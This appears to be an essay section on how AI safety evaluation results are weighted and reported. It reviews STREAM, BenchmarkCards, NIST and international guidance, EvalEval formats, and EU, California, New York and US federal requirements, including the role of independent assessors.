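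A third factor, severity, is meant to correct this. Yu and colleagues illustrate it with copyright claims against a platform that handles about 3.65 million queries a year and has a 0.6% failure rate. They roughly estimate that 1% of queries are relevant, 0.2% of failures lead to legal action and a typical award is $31,591. Multiplying these figures gives about $14,000 a year, which they round to $10,000.

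That typical award is an average on a logarithmic scale, which gives less weight to the few very large awards, but the expected loss should be calculated from the ordinary average. If awards follow a lognormal distribution with the spread that Yu and colleagues report, the ordinary average is about 13 times as high, and the expected loss is roughly $180,000. They present their calculation only as an order-of-magnitude illustration, but even the order of magnitude depends on how one treats rare, severe cases.

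Estimates of total harm can also reflect a product's popularity more than its safety. In a trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health, Yu and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time in scenarios about suicide attempts. But they estimated about 14 times as much potential harm for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. A public health agency might want that estimate, but a school choosing between the two models should look at the failure rates.

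If a safety report gives the unweighted rate for every hazard and lists the prevalence estimate, with its source, in a separate column, readers can apply weights that suit their own users. For the most severe hazards, the report should also state how many attempts an attacker needed, since one success may be enough to cause serious harm.

### What existing standards leave out

STREAM is the most detailed existing standard for reporting dangerous capabilities. McCaslin and colleagues set out 28 criteria in six groups, which cover the threat, the test, how the developer got the best performance out of the model, the results, the comparison with people and the conclusions. A developer has to name the exact model version and the safeguards that were active, and give measures of uncertainty and results under alternative conditions. The criteria are demanding, and Reed and colleagues found large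 gaps even in unusually detailed reports.

One criterion requires the developer to state which scores would indicate that a dangerous capability is present or absent, and whether it chose those thresholds before the test. In an example by McCaslin and colleagues, a score below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, is strong evidence that a model can't troubleshoot laboratory work like an expert, while a higher score is only weak evidence that it can. This requirement prevents a developer from quietly changing the threshold after seeing the score.

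STREAM also addresses the objection that a detailed report could help someone build a weapon. A developer can remove sensitive details from the public version if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government safety institute, and includes that body's statement in the report. Readers then have to trust the independent body, but they don't have to rely on the developer alone. The developer can also publish an example question with the dangerous parts blacked out.

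The first version of STREAM covers only chemical and biological benchmarks. Its criteria don't include over-refusal, the capabilities correlation or a list of all the tests the developer ran. It also assesses only the quality of the reporting, so a developer could describe a poor test, or a dangerous model, and still get full marks.

*BenchmarkCards* (Sokol, Daly and colleagues, 2024) provides a template for documenting a benchmark's purpose, data, scoring method, limitations and unsuitable uses, along with the risks it targets. According to the card for BBQ, the test covers only certain kinds of social bias and mainly US English. A card like this could include a warning not to treat BBQ's reading questions as a measure of bias. But it can't show which version of a model a developer tested or whether the developer left out a bad result.

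Official guidance on benchmarks is mostly about running them well. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft, AI 800-2, in January 2026. The draft covers how to choose tests, run them, and analyse and report the results. It is voluntary, and NIST took comments until the end of March.

In July, government institutes from ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including the UK, the US, Japan and the EU, built on that draft. They produced the Network's *Best Practice* (2026), which the AI Security Institute announced in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). *Best Practice* advises evaluators to define what they are measuring, measure its components separately and check automatic marking against human judgement. It also warns that automation can push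 evaluators towards whatever a machine can easily mark.

Much of this advice would improve the specimen report, but the document excludes tests of safeguards, refusals and propensities, and the interpretation of results. At most one of the specimen's seven tests, the truthfulness quiz, falls within its scope. The document also excludes studies of how much a model helps people do dangerous tasks, which NIST covers in a separate draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), open for comment until 22 February 2027. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI.

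EvalEval, the research coalition behind the study of social-impact reporting, has built tools for sharing results. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common file format that records who ran a test, which model and settings they used, how they calculated the score and whether a higher score is better. Converters turn output from lm-eval, HELM and Inspect into this format, so evaluators who use those harnesses have little extra work. The format can also store the score's uncertainty and the model's individual answers.

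Batzner and colleagues accept incomplete records because they want to include existing results, which often lack details. The format therefore makes gaps visible but doesn't prevent them. In EvalEval's *Review summary*, a reviewer points out that the format has no flag for averages over a suite of tests. Someone could mistake such an average for the result of one benchmark.

*Evaluation Cards* addresses that problem by tracing each score through five levels, from a family of related benchmarks down to the exact metric. Reuel, Chim and colleagues applied the system to about 100,000 public results. They found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported a score for the same model and benchmark, the outsiders' records included 16.6% of the basic settings on average,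 and the developers' included none.

For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. When several organisations reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Independent results are therefore valuable, but readers need the settings to understand why the scores differ. The system's field for linking to a preregistered plan was empty for all 635 benchmarks.

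Together, these projects provide most of the specimen report. STREAM's criteria could apply to other hazards with some changes, BenchmarkCards could describe each test, and the EvalEval format could hold the results. The main things missing are a requirement to pair harmful requests with harmless ones, the capabilities correlation, and a complete list of the tests a developer ran.

### Who could require such a report

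Leaderboard maintainers could act first, because they can refuse entries that lack a model version, settings or an over-refusal score. Large customers could put the same conditions in their contracts. For academic work, Gringras and Salahshoor suggest that journal editors enforce their checklist and that funders make grants conditional on it. These groups can influence what people submit to them, but they can't make a developer reveal tests it ran in private.

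The European Union has gone furthest towards requiring a detailed report. Under its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, a developer that signs the safety chapter must give the EU's AI Office a model report before it releases one of the most powerful models. In it, the developer must explain how it assessed and reduced the main risks, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random sampling prevents the developer from picking the most flattering examples. According to the International Network's guidance, the Code also requires evaluations to be reproducible and to demonstrate internal and external validity, meaning that the results are sound in themselves and hold outside the test.

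Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign in 2025. However, the Code is a way to comply with the EU's AI Act, which binds developers whether they sign or not. The European Commission can fine them under the Act from August 2026. The bigger limitation for the public is that developers send the full report to the AI Office and have to publish only a summary, and only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Customers could therefore still see one average even if the AI Office receives something like the specimen report.

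California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. The report must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. These duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger the public, but they must explain what kind of information they removed and keep the original for five years.

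SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The specimen's tests of cyberattacks and biological weapons could be relevant to that risk, but its tests of over-refusal and truthfulness normally would not be. The law doesn't prescribe particular tests, languages or confidence intervals. It does prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which might cover a very selective average, although the state would first have to find out about the missing results.

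Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 and provides for an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. That office could eventually ask for results in a standard format, which would make them easier to compare than reports that each company designs for itself.

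The US federal government has relied on voluntary agreements. In August 2026, the White House finalised a framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. In September, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a broader set of commitments. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

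Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The standards could require a log of every safety test and a named person who approves any omission. Such a requirement wouldn't necessarily make the results public, but it would give auditors something to check.

Outside assessors with access to a company are best placed to find unpublished tests. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff members of the evaluator METR access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

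Such assessors could compare a developer's internal records with its published table, confirm how many versions it tested, and check the results with safeguards off. They could also vouch for details too dangerous to publish. But both companies chose their assessors and can change the arrangements, and each of OpenAI's assessors works within an agreed scope. An assessor who examines only deception, for example, couldn't confirm that the developer had disclosed all its jailbreak tests. To show these limits, the published report could state which results each assessor checked, which records they saw, and whether the company removed anything from their findings.
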